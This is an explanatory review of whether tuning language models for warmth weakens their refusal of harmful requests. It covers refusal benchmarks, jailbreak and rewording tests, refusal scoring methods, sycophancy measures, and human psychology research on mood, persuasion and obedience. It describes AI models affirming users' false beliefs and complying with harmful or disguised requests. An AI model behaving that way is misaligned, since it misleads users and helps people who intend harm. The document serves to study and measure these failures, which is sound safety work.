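# Whether tuning a language model for warmth erodes its resistance to harmful requests

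## What warmth tuning is and what it might weaken

Warmth tuning means adjusting a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so that its replies sound friendly and caring. The practice is widespread. OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", Anthropic wants its own to keep a "warm relationship" with users, and firms such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots for friendship and romance, according to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute. They add that developers assume they can change how a model talks without changing its other properties.

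There is some reason to doubt the assumption. A chatbot fairly often has to disappoint users, by telling them they are wrong about medicine or history or by refusing to help with fraud or weapons. Among people, the wish to seem warm can get in the way of honesty, and a good mood may make a listener less critical. Whether anything similar happens in language models is an empirical question, and it is easy to muddle because "warm" and "unsafe" can each mean several things.

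### How a chatbot gets its manner

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. At this stage it will continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then turn it into an assistant through instruction training, in which it learns from instructions paired with good answers.

Developers also train models to refuse, which here means declining a request because granting it would do harm. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which developers train the model further on safety data and on judgements, by people or by another AI, about which replies are better. This often gives the model a "refusal mechanism", so that it identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

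Models also decline questions they lack the knowledge to answer, which is a separate habit from refusing harmful requests. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers trained both habits into the same models, one after the other. Models that learned safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second turned down harmful requests at high rates but became much worse at answering ordinary questions. Models trained in the reverse order kept their general ability. A stage of training can evidently disrupt abilities it was not meant to change.

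Developers usually set a model's manner, or persona, last, and they have three main ways to do it. One is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. When the examples target how the model replies more than what information it gives, developers call this persona training or character training. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from role-play, in which a model takes on the identity of a particular person or a job such as tutor. After persona training, the model still presents itself as an AI assistant but talks differently.

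Warmth fine-tuning is persona training on replies reworded to sound warmer, with the same content. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the Oxford work, prints the instructions given to the model that reworded the replies. They told it to keep every fact, express empathy, validate the user's feelings, say "we", and write as if to a trusted friend. For cold fine-tuning, the matched control, the instructions asked for direct and concise replies without reassurance or emotional language. The control matters because fine-tuning can have side effects whatever the examples contain.

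A system prompt is cheaper. It is a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of the conversation, and it leaves the model's internal settings as they were. Steering works at a lower level. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To steer the model, a researcher adds a fixed direction to them while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. Researchers often find v by running the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as joyful and neutral, and subtracting one average activation from the other. They have also looked for a refusal direction, which separates a model's activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones.

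### Warmth and its neighbours

The definition of warmth comes from social psychology. According to the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002, people judge others on warmth, meaning whether they intend to help or harm, and competence, meaning whether they can act on that intent. Ibrahim and colleagues apply the idea of warmth to chatbots, defining a model as warm to the degree that its replies lead readers to infer friendly intent. This definition concerns the reader's impression, so a model can be warm without feeling anything.

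Several qualities are easy to mistake for warmth. Suppose a user writes that they have just failed a third driving test and asks whether examiners have a quota of people to fail. Suppose also that there is no quota. Each of the invented replies below is meant to show one quality as purely as possible.

| Quality | Meaning | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Comes across as meaning well | "Ugh, three times is rough, and I'm rooting for you. There's no quota, though. Shall we look at your marking sheet together?" |
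| Cheerfulness | Upbeat tone, whoever is listening | "No quota! Fourth time lucky!" |
| Empathy | Grasps what the other person feels | "It sounds as if you're starting to wonder whether you'll ever pass." |
| Politeness | Observes the courtesies | "Thank you for your question. I'm afraid there is no such quota." |
| Agreeableness | Lasting trait: cooperative, trusting, averse to conflict | "You could well be right about the quota. I wouldn't want to argue." |
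| Helpfulness | Serves the user's purpose | "No. Your marking sheet lists the faults; practise those first." |

Only the agreeable reply in the table compromises on the facts. If warmth included agreement, warm models would agree more by definition, and there would be nothing to investigate. But warmth and agreement are harder to separate in practice than in the table. An instruction to validate users' feelings is close to an instruction to validate their beliefs, and a model trained on thousands of validating replies may not distinguish the two.

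### Four ways to fail

Studies of warm models measure at least four kinds of failure, which people often conflate. A series of small changes to one message is enough to show how they differ.

A user writes, "I've had a miserable week. Do banks ever ring customers to ask for their PIN?" The correct answer is no, so a model that says yes makes a **factual error**. The user then adds, "I think they do." If a model that answered the plain question correctly now switches to "You're right, some banks do", it shows **sycophancy**, which means affirming what the user believes regardless of whether it is correct. Next, the user asks for a telephone script for talking pensioners out of their PINs. A model that writes one shows **harmful compliance**, because it helps with a plainly harmful request. Finally, the user disguises the request for the script to get past the model's refusal training. This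 is a jailbreak, and **jailbreak susceptibility** is how often such attempts work.

A model might well answer the first message correctly, give in to the second, refuse the third and comply with the fourth. Another might get the first one wrong but refuse to provide the script however the request is disguised. A researcher who ran only one of the four tests would see neither pattern.

Sycophancy needs the most care, since agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes three cases: genuine agreement with a correct claim, agreement with a false one, and flattery, which can accompany either. If the correct sum is 6 and the user says 5, the reply "5, and you're fantastic" is both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets a stricter test with three conditions: the user gave some cue, the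 reply shifted towards it, and the shift made the reply a worse guide to what is true or well reasoned. Comforting the user about a miserable week does not meet the third condition.

Ibrahim and colleagues measure sycophancy by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with a false belief attached:

sycophancy = error rate with the false belief − error rate without it

Questions that a model gets wrong both times cancel out, so simple ignorance does not count as flattery.

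Harmful compliance and jailbreak susceptibility are also distinct, though they look more alike. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in its plain form and in four rewordings with the same meaning. Rewording did not make the models more dangerous on average. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a rewording and the plain form showed a significant difference, and in most of those the rewording drew safer answers. Yet between 5% and 13% of the requests that a model handled safely in plain form drew an unsafe answer in at least one rewording. When the researchers sent two of the models each plain request five times, no safe verdict turned unsafe, so chance does not explain these failures. Testing only plain requests therefore misses some failures that appear even under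 mild rewording, without a purpose-built attack.

The name a researcher gives a measure is not a reliable guide to whether it tests harmful compliance or jailbreaking. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report a "jailbreak success rate" for warm models, but the 300 prompts they used are direct harmful instructions, so the rate measures harmful compliance. Their second test, which uses 165 attack-style prompts and 100 plain ones, comes closer to measuring jailbreaking.

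### How researchers score a refusal

To measure refusal, researchers send a model a standard list of harmful requests, a refusal benchmark, and count the unsafe answers. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, has 520 harmful behaviours in the form of instructions, according to *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026). HarmBench has 510. Of these, 200 are plain requests modelled on sets like AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a background passage and 110 with an image. The subjects run from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and misinformation. Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate on such a list as

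ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is one of N prompts meant to draw out the harmful behaviour y, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply, and c is 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

AdvBench, used as written, tests harmful compliance, but not very subtly. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counts the most common words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and finds far too many blunt, self-incriminating ones that even unskilled criminals rarely use. A model could pass simply by refusing requests that contain them.

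The harder problem is determining c, which requires deciding whether each reply was a refusal. The older method, still in use, is keyword matching, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The list in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) includes the word "illegal", so a reply that gave full instructions for a burglary and mentioned that burglary is illegal would be counted as a refusal.

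Keyword matching can overcount or undercount refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared it with classifications by other AI models on thousands of prompts. Keyword matching put the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 32.8%, while the classifying models put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Anthropic's Opus 5, keyword matching gave 7.0% and the classifying models gave 11.5%, because Opus 5 refuses in a conversational way that the keyword list does not cover.

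Keyword scoring is a particular problem for research on warmth because warmth tuning changes the wording that the method relies on. A reply that says "I'm sorry you've had such an awful week" and then gives the telephone script counts as a refusal, while "I care about you too much to help with this one" counts as compliance. The score can therefore change when the model's willingness to help has not, or stay the same when it has. Cheung and Yang use about 30 stock phrases to score responses to their plain harmful requests, so their results need to be read with this problem in mind.

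The newer method is to have a second language model judge each reply. Ibrahim and colleagues did this for AdvBench, asking GPT-4o whether each reply began to answer the request or showed willingness to do so. Two of the researchers agreed on 98.3% of a sample of 235 replies, and GPT-4o agreed with each of them on 91.9%.

Judge models have trouble scoring replies that only partly comply, such as a warning followed by partial help. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that judges' verdicts correlated almost perfectly on needless refusals of harmless requests (r = 0.990), but much less on borderline harmful replies (r = 0.356). Some researchers therefore write explicit rules. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as compliance, and an on-topic reply without usable specifics as a refusal. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly,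 Lu and Bowen, 2024) scores how useful the answer would be to someone with bad intentions, and finds that earlier methods greatly overstate how well jailbreaks work. The choice of scoring method could matter for warm models in particular, because an eager reply with nothing usable in it is a failure by the Oxford question but close to harmless by StrongREJECT's.

### The argument under test

Why expect warmth to weaken refusal at all? One line of thought starts from human psychology:

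1. A good mood lowers people's scrutiny of messages, that is, the effort they put into judging whether the reasons in a message are good ones.
2. Warmth tuning gives a model something that works like a good mood.
3. Refusing harmful requests depends on that kind of scrutiny.
4. So warmth tuning erodes refusal.

Premise 1 is about people, and psychologists have tested it directly. The other two premises extend the argument to language models, and they need much more support than the analogy between a friendly chatbot and a happy person.

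Premise 2 applies a claim about listeners to a speaker. Premise 1 is about the mood of the person who receives a message, but warmth tuning changes how a model sounds when it sends one. People's tone often doesn't match their mood. A waiter in a bad mood, for example, can still charm customers. Premise 2 therefore holds only if training a model to write warmly also changes how it reads, in the same way that a good mood changes how a person reads.

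Premise 3 is more plausible for disguised requests than for plain ones. Spotting the harm in a disguised request may well take something like scrutiny. A request that states its criminal purpose in the first line requires very little, and if a model refuses it by reacting to a few telltale words, it uses no scrutiny that a good mood could lower. So if the argument is sound, warmth tuning should damage jailbreak resistance more than the refusal of plain requests.

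A rival explanation reaches the same conclusion without appealing to mood. People who want to come across as warm attend to others' feelings and avoid contradicting them. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore expect warm language and accommodating behaviour to occur together in the human text that models learn from, so training that strengthens one may strengthen the other. Their prediction is about accuracy, especially when the right answer contradicts the user. Cheung and Yang extend the idea to harmful requests. They argue that speakers in ordinary dialogue rarely have to be warm and set limits at the same time, so a model that learns warmth from such dialogue also learns compliance.

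The two routes lead to different predictions. If the cause is mood, steering a model towards happiness should weaken its refusals even when its replies are no friendlier to the user. If the cause is the association in the text between warmth and compliance, cheerfulness alone should do little harm, and a developer could break the association by training on examples in which a warm speaker refuses.

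## Good mood and the scrutiny of messages in people

The argument's first premise, that a good mood lowers people's scrutiny of messages, comes from persuasion experiments that psychologists began in the late 1980s. These psychologists distinguish systematic processing, in which a person considers a message's arguments and changes their mind only as far as those arguments justify, from heuristic processing, in which a person relies on a simple cue such as the speaker's prestige or likeableness. In these terms, the premise is that happy people process messages less systematically.

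In *Affective Ingredients*, a review of how feelings affect thinking, Gasper and Spencer (2018) describe a mood as a diffuse, lasting feeling that generally has no obvious cause, whereas an emotion is a brief reaction to something in particular. Both vary in valence, from pleasant to unpleasant, and in arousal, from activated to calm. Most of the experiments compare mildly happy people with mildly sad or neutral ones, so they mainly test the effects of valence.

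### Strong arguments and weak arguments

Evidence that happy people are easier to persuade does not show that they scrutinize messages less. In 1965 Irving Janis and colleagues found that people who ate while reading a persuasive text changed their minds more than people who did not eat. Perhaps the food made readers careless, so they accepted poor arguments. Or perhaps the pleasure of eating made them feel better about whatever they were reading about, in which case good and bad arguments would have gained equally. Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990) point out in *Mood and persuasion* that studies of this kind cannot separate the two explanations, because they typically used only one version of the message. They make the same criticism of a 1985 experiment on smokers that Schwarz helped to run.

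To solve this problem, experimenters vary the quality of the arguments as well as the mood. They write two messages in favour of the same proposal, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones. Some participants first do something that cheers them up, such as watching a comedy sketch or writing about a happy event. The experimenters may present this as a separate study so that participants don't connect it with what follows. Each participant then hears or reads one of the messages and reports their attitude to the proposal.

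If people are weighing the arguments, strong ones should persuade them much more than weak ones do. If they aren't, the two messages should have much the same effect. The measure of scrutiny is therefore a gap:

gap = attitude after strong arguments − attitude after weak arguments

The effect of mood on scrutiny is then a difference between two gaps:

effect of a good mood = gap when happy − gap when neutral

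The figures in this table are illustrative. They show how far each group might shift towards the proposal, in points on an attitude scale.

| Listeners (illustrative figures) | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mood | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Happy, and scrutinising less | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Happy, and simply easier to please | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

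The happy listeners in the second row are no easier to persuade on average than the neutral ones, but bad arguments work better on them and good arguments work worse. Those in the third row are more easily persuaded by any argument, but they still respond to the difference between a good argument and a bad one, so their mood has not changed their scrutiny. An experimenter who used only weak arguments would see more persuasion in both happy groups and could not tell them apart.

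As a second measure, researchers often ask participants to list their thoughts about the message. People who weigh a message should have more favourable thoughts about strong arguments and more unfavourable ones about weak arguments.

### The founding experiments

Worth and Mackie (1987) gave a message with nine arguments to people in a good mood and to people whose mood they had not altered. The strength of the arguments mattered less to the happy group. The experimenters also varied whether the speaker was an expert. Happy people tended to rely on this more, as one would expect if they were looking for a shortcut, but the effect was small and only marginally significant.

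In two further experiments, Mackie and Worth (1989) varied how long people could spend reading a message that argued against their existing views. Some participants saw it on a computer screen for just long enough to read it once, and others could read it for as long as they liked. Under the time limit, the strong message persuaded neutral readers more than the weak one did, while happy readers responded similarly to both. Without the limit, happy readers spent longer on the message than neutral readers did and were persuaded more by the strong message than by the weak one. The result held with two ways of inducing the mood and two issues.

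Meanwhile a German group ran two experiments on 162 female students, which Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1990) published in a paper also titled *Mood and persuasion*. In the first, 87 women took part. Most of them spent 15 minutes writing a vivid account of a pleasant or an unpleasant event in their lives, supposedly to help the researchers construct a questionnaire. They then listened to a tape that argued, well or badly, for raising the fees that students paid for services. The experimenters told some of the women that the study was about language comprehension and told the others to attend to the quality of the arguments. A control group heard no tape and wrote no account. Afterwards the women recommended a fee, in Deutschmarks:

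| Mood and instruction | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad, "language study" | 54.00 | 48.75 | 5.25 |
| Happy, "language study" | 51.11 | 56.43 | −5.32 |
| Sad, "judge the arguments" | 59.29 | 45.63 | 13.66 |
| Happy, "judge the arguments" | 53.98 | 47.78 | 6.20 |

The control group recommended 48.44 marks. In the language study, sad women recommended well above that only when the arguments were strong. Happy women were no more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones, and even recommended more after the weak ones. That reversal is probably noise, since they rated their approval of the increase at 4.6 after strong arguments and 4.7 after weak ones on a nine-point scale. Averaged over both tapes, the happy women recommended about 54 marks and the sad women about 51, so overall persuasion did not differ greatly.

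When the experimenters asked the women to pay attention to the arguments, the happy women also distinguished strong arguments from weak ones. The gap between their responses to the two was less than half that of sad women given the same instruction, though slightly larger than that of sad women not given it.

The lists of thoughts fit this pattern. In the language study, favourable thoughts made up 31% of sad women's responses to strong arguments and 6% of their responses to weak ones. For happy women the figures were 14% and 16%.

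The happy women could tell a good argument from a bad one when asked, which complicates the idea that happy people are gullible. At the end of the experiment, everyone rated the strength of the arguments from 1 to 9. The average was 6.0 for the strong tape and 3.5 for the weak one, and mood made no difference to the ratings. The happy women had just not used that knowledge when deciding what to think about the fees.

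The second experiment, with 75 women, tested whether strong arguments persuaded sad listeners more than weak ones because sad listeners thought about the message. Half of the women had to do simple sums while they listened. The sums eliminated the advantage of strong arguments among sad women but made no difference among happy women, presumably because the happy women were already giving the message little thought.

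### Four explanations

Psychologists agree more about the basic result, that a good mood tends to reduce people's scrutiny of messages, than about its cause. Their four main explanations differ in what should restore that scrutiny.

| Explanation | What a good mood does | What should restore scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced capacity | Fills the mind with pleasant thoughts | More time |
| All is well | Suggests that effort is unnecessary | A reason to make the effort |
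| Mood protection | Gives people a feeling they want to keep | A message that is pleasant to think about |
| Endorsement | Encourages whatever style of thinking is in play | Getting people to think carefully beforehand |

Mackie and Worth favoured the reduced-capacity explanation, in which happy people are willing to think about a message but less able to, because a good mood brings many other pleasant things to mind. That would explain why their happy readers took longer when they could and then scrutinised the message normally. Readers who lacked motivation would have had little reason to spend the extra time.

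Schwarz and colleagues preferred the second explanation. They suggested that people treat their mood as information about their situation. People in a bad mood infer that something is wrong and needs careful analysis, while people in a good mood infer that their surroundings are safe and that a rule of thumb will do. On this view, happy people can scrutinize a message but see no need to. The main evidence is that an instruction alone restored scrutiny in the fees experiment. The tape ran at a fixed speed, so the instruction could not have given the women more time to listen, and it should have helped little if their minds were already fully occupied.

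Neither experiment fully settles whether a good mood reduces people's capacity to scrutinise a message. Schwarz and colleagues note that telling people to take as long as they like may hint that the experimenter wants a considered answer, so the extra time in Mackie and Worth's experiment may have acted as an instruction to think carefully. But they concede that their own argument has a similar weakness, because women who were attending to the arguments may have taken longer to think after the tape had ended. They conclude only that any loss of capacity is unlikely to be severe. According to Gasper and Spencer, later research suggests that a good mood may not reduce capacity and could even increase it, and the capacity explanation has gone out of favour.

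The third explanation, which psychologists call the hedonic contingency view, is that happy people choose what to think about partly by how it will make them feel. Almost anything will cheer up a sad person, but a happy person who thinks hard about a gloomy message may end up feeling worse. If this is right, a good mood should sometimes increase scrutiny.

In the first experiment of *Positive mood can increase or decrease message scrutiny* (Wegener, Petty and Smith, 1995), happy people scrutinised a message more than neutral people did when it posed no threat to their mood. In the second, happy people scrutinised an uplifting message more than sad people did, and a depressing message less. These results suggest another explanation for the founding experiments. A proposal to raise student fees is unwelcome to students, so the happy women may have been avoiding an unpleasant subject. They might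 have scrutinised a more pleasant proposal more closely than the other participants did.

It is a good objection, but the 1995 evidence also has a weakness. According to Handley and Lassiter (2002), in *Mood and Information Processing*, the uplifting message in the second experiment argued for something the participants already supported, and the depressing one argued for something they opposed. The experiment therefore can't easily separate the wish to stay cheerful from the wish to hear agreeable opinions. When Handley and Lassiter reused the 1995 materials, their happy participants again processed the uplifting message more thoroughly than the depressing one, but so did their sad participants, provided nobody had told them beforehand how the message would make them feel. Perhaps sad people look for cheerful material to repair their mood. If so, protecting a good mood is one case of a wider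 habit of managing mood, and happy and sad people differ less than Wegener and colleagues supposed.

Happy people don't always avoid bad news. Gasper and Spencer describe several experiments in which a good mood made people more willing to face criticism or worrying information about themselves, apparently because feeling good helped them cope with it. Gasper and Zawadzki found in 2012 that happy people sought out criticism when they needed help to improve, while sad people sought it when they didn't need that help. The mood-protection account should therefore be narrowed to say that happy people avoid unpleasant messages when they have no use for them.

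The fourth explanation is the most radical. In *The affective control of thought*, Huntsinger, Isbell and Clore (2014) argue that neither happiness nor sadness has its own thinking style. A good mood encourages people to use whatever style they are already inclined to use, and a bad mood discourages them from using it. *Affect-as-information about processing styles* describes feelings as making the currently dominant way of thinking seem more or less worth using. On this account, happy people usually look careless because people usually reach for rules of thumb first.

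The account predicts that if an experimenter first gets people to think carefully and in detail, a good mood will make them more careful still. Gasper and Spencer report that the usual effects reversed in experiments of this kind. For example, happy people normally commit the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone) more often than sad people, but this pattern reversed when the experimenters first primed detailed thinking.

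It is unclear how far the reversals that Gasper and Spencer list apply to persuasion. They concern attention to shapes, judgements about groups, creativity and errors of reasoning, and none comes from a test with strong and weak arguments. There is also a dispute about whether the account is new. Defenders of the older view can reply that happy people rely on what they already know, and that the priming has merely added a procedure to that knowledge. The two accounts would then agree about the results and differ only in terminology.

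Of the four explanations, reduced capacity looks weakest. The other three could each be partly right, since a person might feel safe, wish to stay cheerful and go along with their first inclination at the same time. Under all three, a happy person can still scrutinise a message.

Gasper and Spencer describe a theory, developed mainly by René Ziegler, that happy people expect good things and scrutinise whatever contradicts that expectation. On this theory, a happy listener scrutinises an untrustworthy speaker more closely than a trustworthy one, who fits the listener's expectations. Surprise also seems to matter apart from mood. *Mood and Multiple Source Characteristics* describes an earlier experiment in which argument strength made a difference only when the speaker was a dislikable expert or a likable non-expert.

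### Happiness and spotting lies

Mood can also affect how closely people scrutinise a speaker's honesty. Forgas and East (2008) put people in different moods and showed them filmed interviews with people who denied a theft, some of whom were lying. Sad viewers were more sceptical and better at detecting the liars, while happy viewers were more trusting.

This seems like the persuasion result in another setting, but it could happen in two ways. Forgas suggests in *Affect and Gullibility* that mood may affect trust both by changing what people expect of others and by changing how carefully they process information. Only the second involves scrutiny, since someone who disbelieved everybody would catch every liar without examining any of them.

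Suppose that ten liars and ten honest people appear on film. Happy viewers call five of the liars and two of the honest people guilty, while sad viewers call seven of the liars and four of the honest people guilty. The sad viewers catch more liars, but the gap between the two rates is 30 percentage points for both groups, so neither is better at telling lies from truth. The size of this gap is the measure of scrutiny, as it is with strong and weak arguments. A finding that sad viewers are more sceptical in general therefore supports the first premise less than it seems to, because at least part of their success at catching liars may come from suspicion.

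### How large and how conditional the effect is

In 2005 Craig Hullett published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many experiments on mood and persuasion. Gasper and Spencer cite it as evidence that the strength of an argument matters less to happy people, which supports the first premise. They also cite it for an important exception, that happy people do scrutinise messages that are pleasant to think about.

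In the fees experiment, among women who were not told to judge the arguments, the gap between the fees recommended after strong and weak arguments was 10.6 marks larger for sad women than for happy ones. That is more than a fifth of the fee that the control group recommended. The difference in mood was slight. On a scale from 1 to 9, the happy group rated how they felt at 7.0 on average, and the sad group at 6.1. But the experiment had only 87 women in nine groups, fewer than ten per group on average, so the estimates are very imprecise and we can be more confident about the direction of the effect than its size.

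The comparison group also matters. Every woman who heard the fees tape was in either a good or a bad mood, so the experiment cannot show whether happiness lowered scrutiny or sadness raised it. Worth and Mackie did include a neutral group, and their results suggest that happiness lowered it. Martinie, Almecija and colleagues (2017) found a different pattern in *Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change*. They showed film clips to 116 French students and then had them write an essay in favour of a four-year bachelor's degree, which the students opposed. People who freely agree to argue against their own opinion often shift towards what they have written, to relieve the discomfort. Happy and neutral students who had a choice about writing the essay both shifted by about two points on a ten-point scale, clearly more than those without a choice. Only the sad students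 differed from the neutral ones, in that having a choice did not affect how far they shifted.

This is only weak evidence against the premise, because changing one's mind to relieve discomfort isn't the same as weighing someone else's arguments. Students also reported feeling very slightly less pleasant after the cheerful clips than before, while the neutral clips lowered mood somewhat more. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about people who are actually happy.

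The effect of a good mood can reverse depending on when the mood is induced. In an experiment that Schwarz and colleagues describe, Bless, Mackie and Schwarz induced a happy or sad mood either before people heard a message or afterwards, just before they gave their opinion. When the mood came first, happy people responded less to the quality of the arguments than sad people did, which is the usual result. On a nine-point scale, happy people's approval of the proposal averaged 3.6 after strong arguments and 3.4 after weak ones, against 4.1 and 1.9 for sad people. When the mood came after the message, happy people responded more to the quality of the arguments than sad people did, averaging 5.2 after strong arguments and 1.6 after weak ones, against 3.8 and 2.3.

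The researchers argue that happy people took a short cut both times. Those who had heard the message in a neutral mood before becoming happy could rely on a summary of it, such as "those were pretty good arguments", and a summary produces more extreme opinions than a detailed memory of good and bad points. A second experiment supports this. When the experimenters first asked people to rate the arguments overall, the gap was 2.7 points for happy people and 1.0 for sad people. When they first asked people to count the arguments instead, happy people showed no gap in the expected direction, while the gap was 1.0 for sad people and 1.1 for neutral people. So a larger gap indicates more scrutiny only if people were already in the mood when the message arrived.

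Some of what psychologists have credited to happiness may be due to the confidence that often comes with it. Tiedens and Linton found in 2001 that argument quality mattered less to people who felt certain, whether they were contented, angry or sad about something definite, than to people who felt worried, surprised or sad about something uncertain. Contentment and anger had similar effects, even though one is pleasant and the other is not.

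Later research has also moved away from the original test, which makes it harder to say how well the effect has held up. In *Message Sidedness in Health Claims*, Lin and Wang (2021) showed 123 Taiwanese students a scene from either *Pretty Woman* or *Ordinary People*, to make them happy or sad. The students then evaluated a healthy food product whose label either made only favourable claims or also admitted a drawback. Lin and Wang expected happy people to prefer the one-sided claims and sad people the two-sided ones, and they report that mood did change the effect. But an admitted drawback, such as "not very tasty" in their first experiment, is bad news as well as a sign of honesty. Happy people might dislike it because it spoils their mood, so the result fits mood protection about as well as it fits a loss of scrutiny. This study had no neutral group either.

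The most important condition is how motivated and able people already are to think about the message. Gasper and Spencer report evidence that mood changes the depth of thinking mainly when motivation and ability are moderate. When both are very low or very high, mood changes how much people like the message, as in the last row of the illustrative table. Not all research agrees, but the founding experiments fit the first claim well. Distraction removed the difference between moods by stopping sad people from thinking, and extra time removed it by letting happy people think. In the fees experiment, telling happy women to judge the arguments widened their gap by 11.5 marks, slightly more than the difference between happy and sad women without that instruction.

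## Good mood, agreeableness and saying yes to requests

The persuasion experiments measured what people came to believe, but complying with a harmful request is an action, and people can comply with a request even when they doubt the reason given for it. A bank clerk might doubt a customer's explanation and still make the transfer because refusing would be awkward. So the closest human evidence comes from experiments in which someone makes a request.

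Psychologists have often found that people in a good mood say yes to requests more than others do. A good mood might make people more compliant, whatever the request. Or it might make them more helpful, in which case they should say yes more often only when doing so helps somebody. Most of the experiments can't show which explanation is right, because the experimenters asked for something kind or at least harmless.

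### Helping strangers and annoying them

Alice Isen and Paula Levin did separate the two in 1972. They gave cookies to some of 52 male students working in college libraries. A student then asked each man to volunteer as an assistant in a psychology experiment. Some were told that the job was to help the participants, and others that it was to distract them, which the participants would find annoying. The men who got cookies were more willing than the others to help, but less willing to distract.

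The cookies did not make both jobs more popular, as they should have if a good mood raised compliance in general. A greater wish to please the student who asked would not explain this, since either job would have been a favour to that student. The happy men seem to have considered the people each job would affect. The experiment was small, with about 13 men in each group, and an annoying noise is much less harmful than fraud. But it is the most direct test of the question, and its result is evidence against the idea that happy people will agree to anything.

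Isen and Levin's better-known second experiment matters less here because it tested spontaneous kindness rather than compliance with a request. People who found a dime in a payphone were far more likely than others to help a stranger pick up dropped papers without being asked. Weyant and Clark failed to reproduce the effect in 1977.

Carlson, Charlin and Miller (1988), in *Positive Mood and Helping Behavior*, reviewed earlier experiments and compared the helpfulness of 61 groups of happy participants with that of people in a neutral mood. Judges read how each experiment was run and rated its circumstances, and the reviewers used these ratings to test which of six explanations best predicted where a good mood would have a large effect on helping. Four did well, including the explanations that happy people help in order to stay happy and that pleasant events give people a kinder view of others.

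Neither of those explanations implies that happy people will do harm on request. If doing harm is unpleasant, the wish to stay happy even gives a cheerful person a reason to refuse. Some evidence suggests that it is unpleasant. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023) told people to shred various objects, including live-looking bugs, in a doctored coffee grinder. People felt worse after being told to destroy bugs than after being told to destroy something else. But the study didn't vary people's mood beforehand, so it is a guess that cheerful people refuse more often. Discomfort also didn't guarantee refusal, since people were more willing to kill the bugs when instructed to than when the experimenter reminded them that the choice was theirs.

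The best evidence that a good mood makes people more compliant in general comes from field experiments Forgas published in 1998. Students in a library found a folder on their desk with cheerful or gloomy pictures and text. A few minutes later, another student asked them for some sheets of paper, either politely or rudely. The cheerful students took a kinder view of the request and were more likely to grant it, and mood made more difference when the request was rude. So a good mood can make people overlook something wrong with a request.

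However, the happy people overlooked bad manners, and giving paper to someone rude still helps them and hurts nobody. Forgas's explanation also differs from the one in the persuasion research. He argues that a rude request is unusual, so people have to think harder about it, which gives their mood more opportunity to affect their judgement. On that account, happy people say yes to a rude stranger because they think about the request and judge it favourably, not because they fail to think.

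These studies suggest that a good mood makes people more willing to help, but they do not show that it makes people more willing to do harm. However, someone who makes a harmful request usually wants the result, so granting it also helps that person. When the victim is in plain view, as in the library study, happy people seem to weigh the harm. If the asker conceals the victim, the listener sees only a person who needs a favour, and happy people may well be more willing than others to grant it.

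### Agreeable people in a game of electric shocks

A chatbot's manner is the same from one conversation to the next, so a personality trait seems a better comparison than a passing mood. The obvious candidate is agreeableness. Psychologists who divide personality into five broad traits treat a tendency to comply as part of it. Habashi and Wegener also found in 2008 that agreeable people were more easily persuaded than disagreeable people by both strong and weak arguments, but were no less discriminating between the two.

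The most relevant experiments build on Stanley Milgram's work in the 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly powerful electric shocks, which were fake. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum voltage.

*Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) studied people who had taken part in a French version of Milgram's experiment, presented to them as the pilot of a television game show. The participant asked a contestant 27 questions and had to give a shock for each wrong answer, starting at 20 volts and rising in steps of 20 to 460. The contestant was an actor in a closed chamber. From 80 volts the participant heard recorded grunts, then screams and pleas to stop, and eventually silence.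 If the participant hesitated, the host urged them on up to five times, finally by asking what the audience would think. In the standard version, 81% continued to 460 volts.

About eight months later, an interviewer phoned the participants for what seemed to be an unrelated opinion survey, which included a 40-adjective personality questionnaire. Among the 66 people who answered, those who were more agreeable had tended to give stronger shocks (a rank correlation of 0.26), as had those who were more conscientious, or dutiful and organised (0.34). Extraversion, openness and neuroticism had no detectable link with shock strength.

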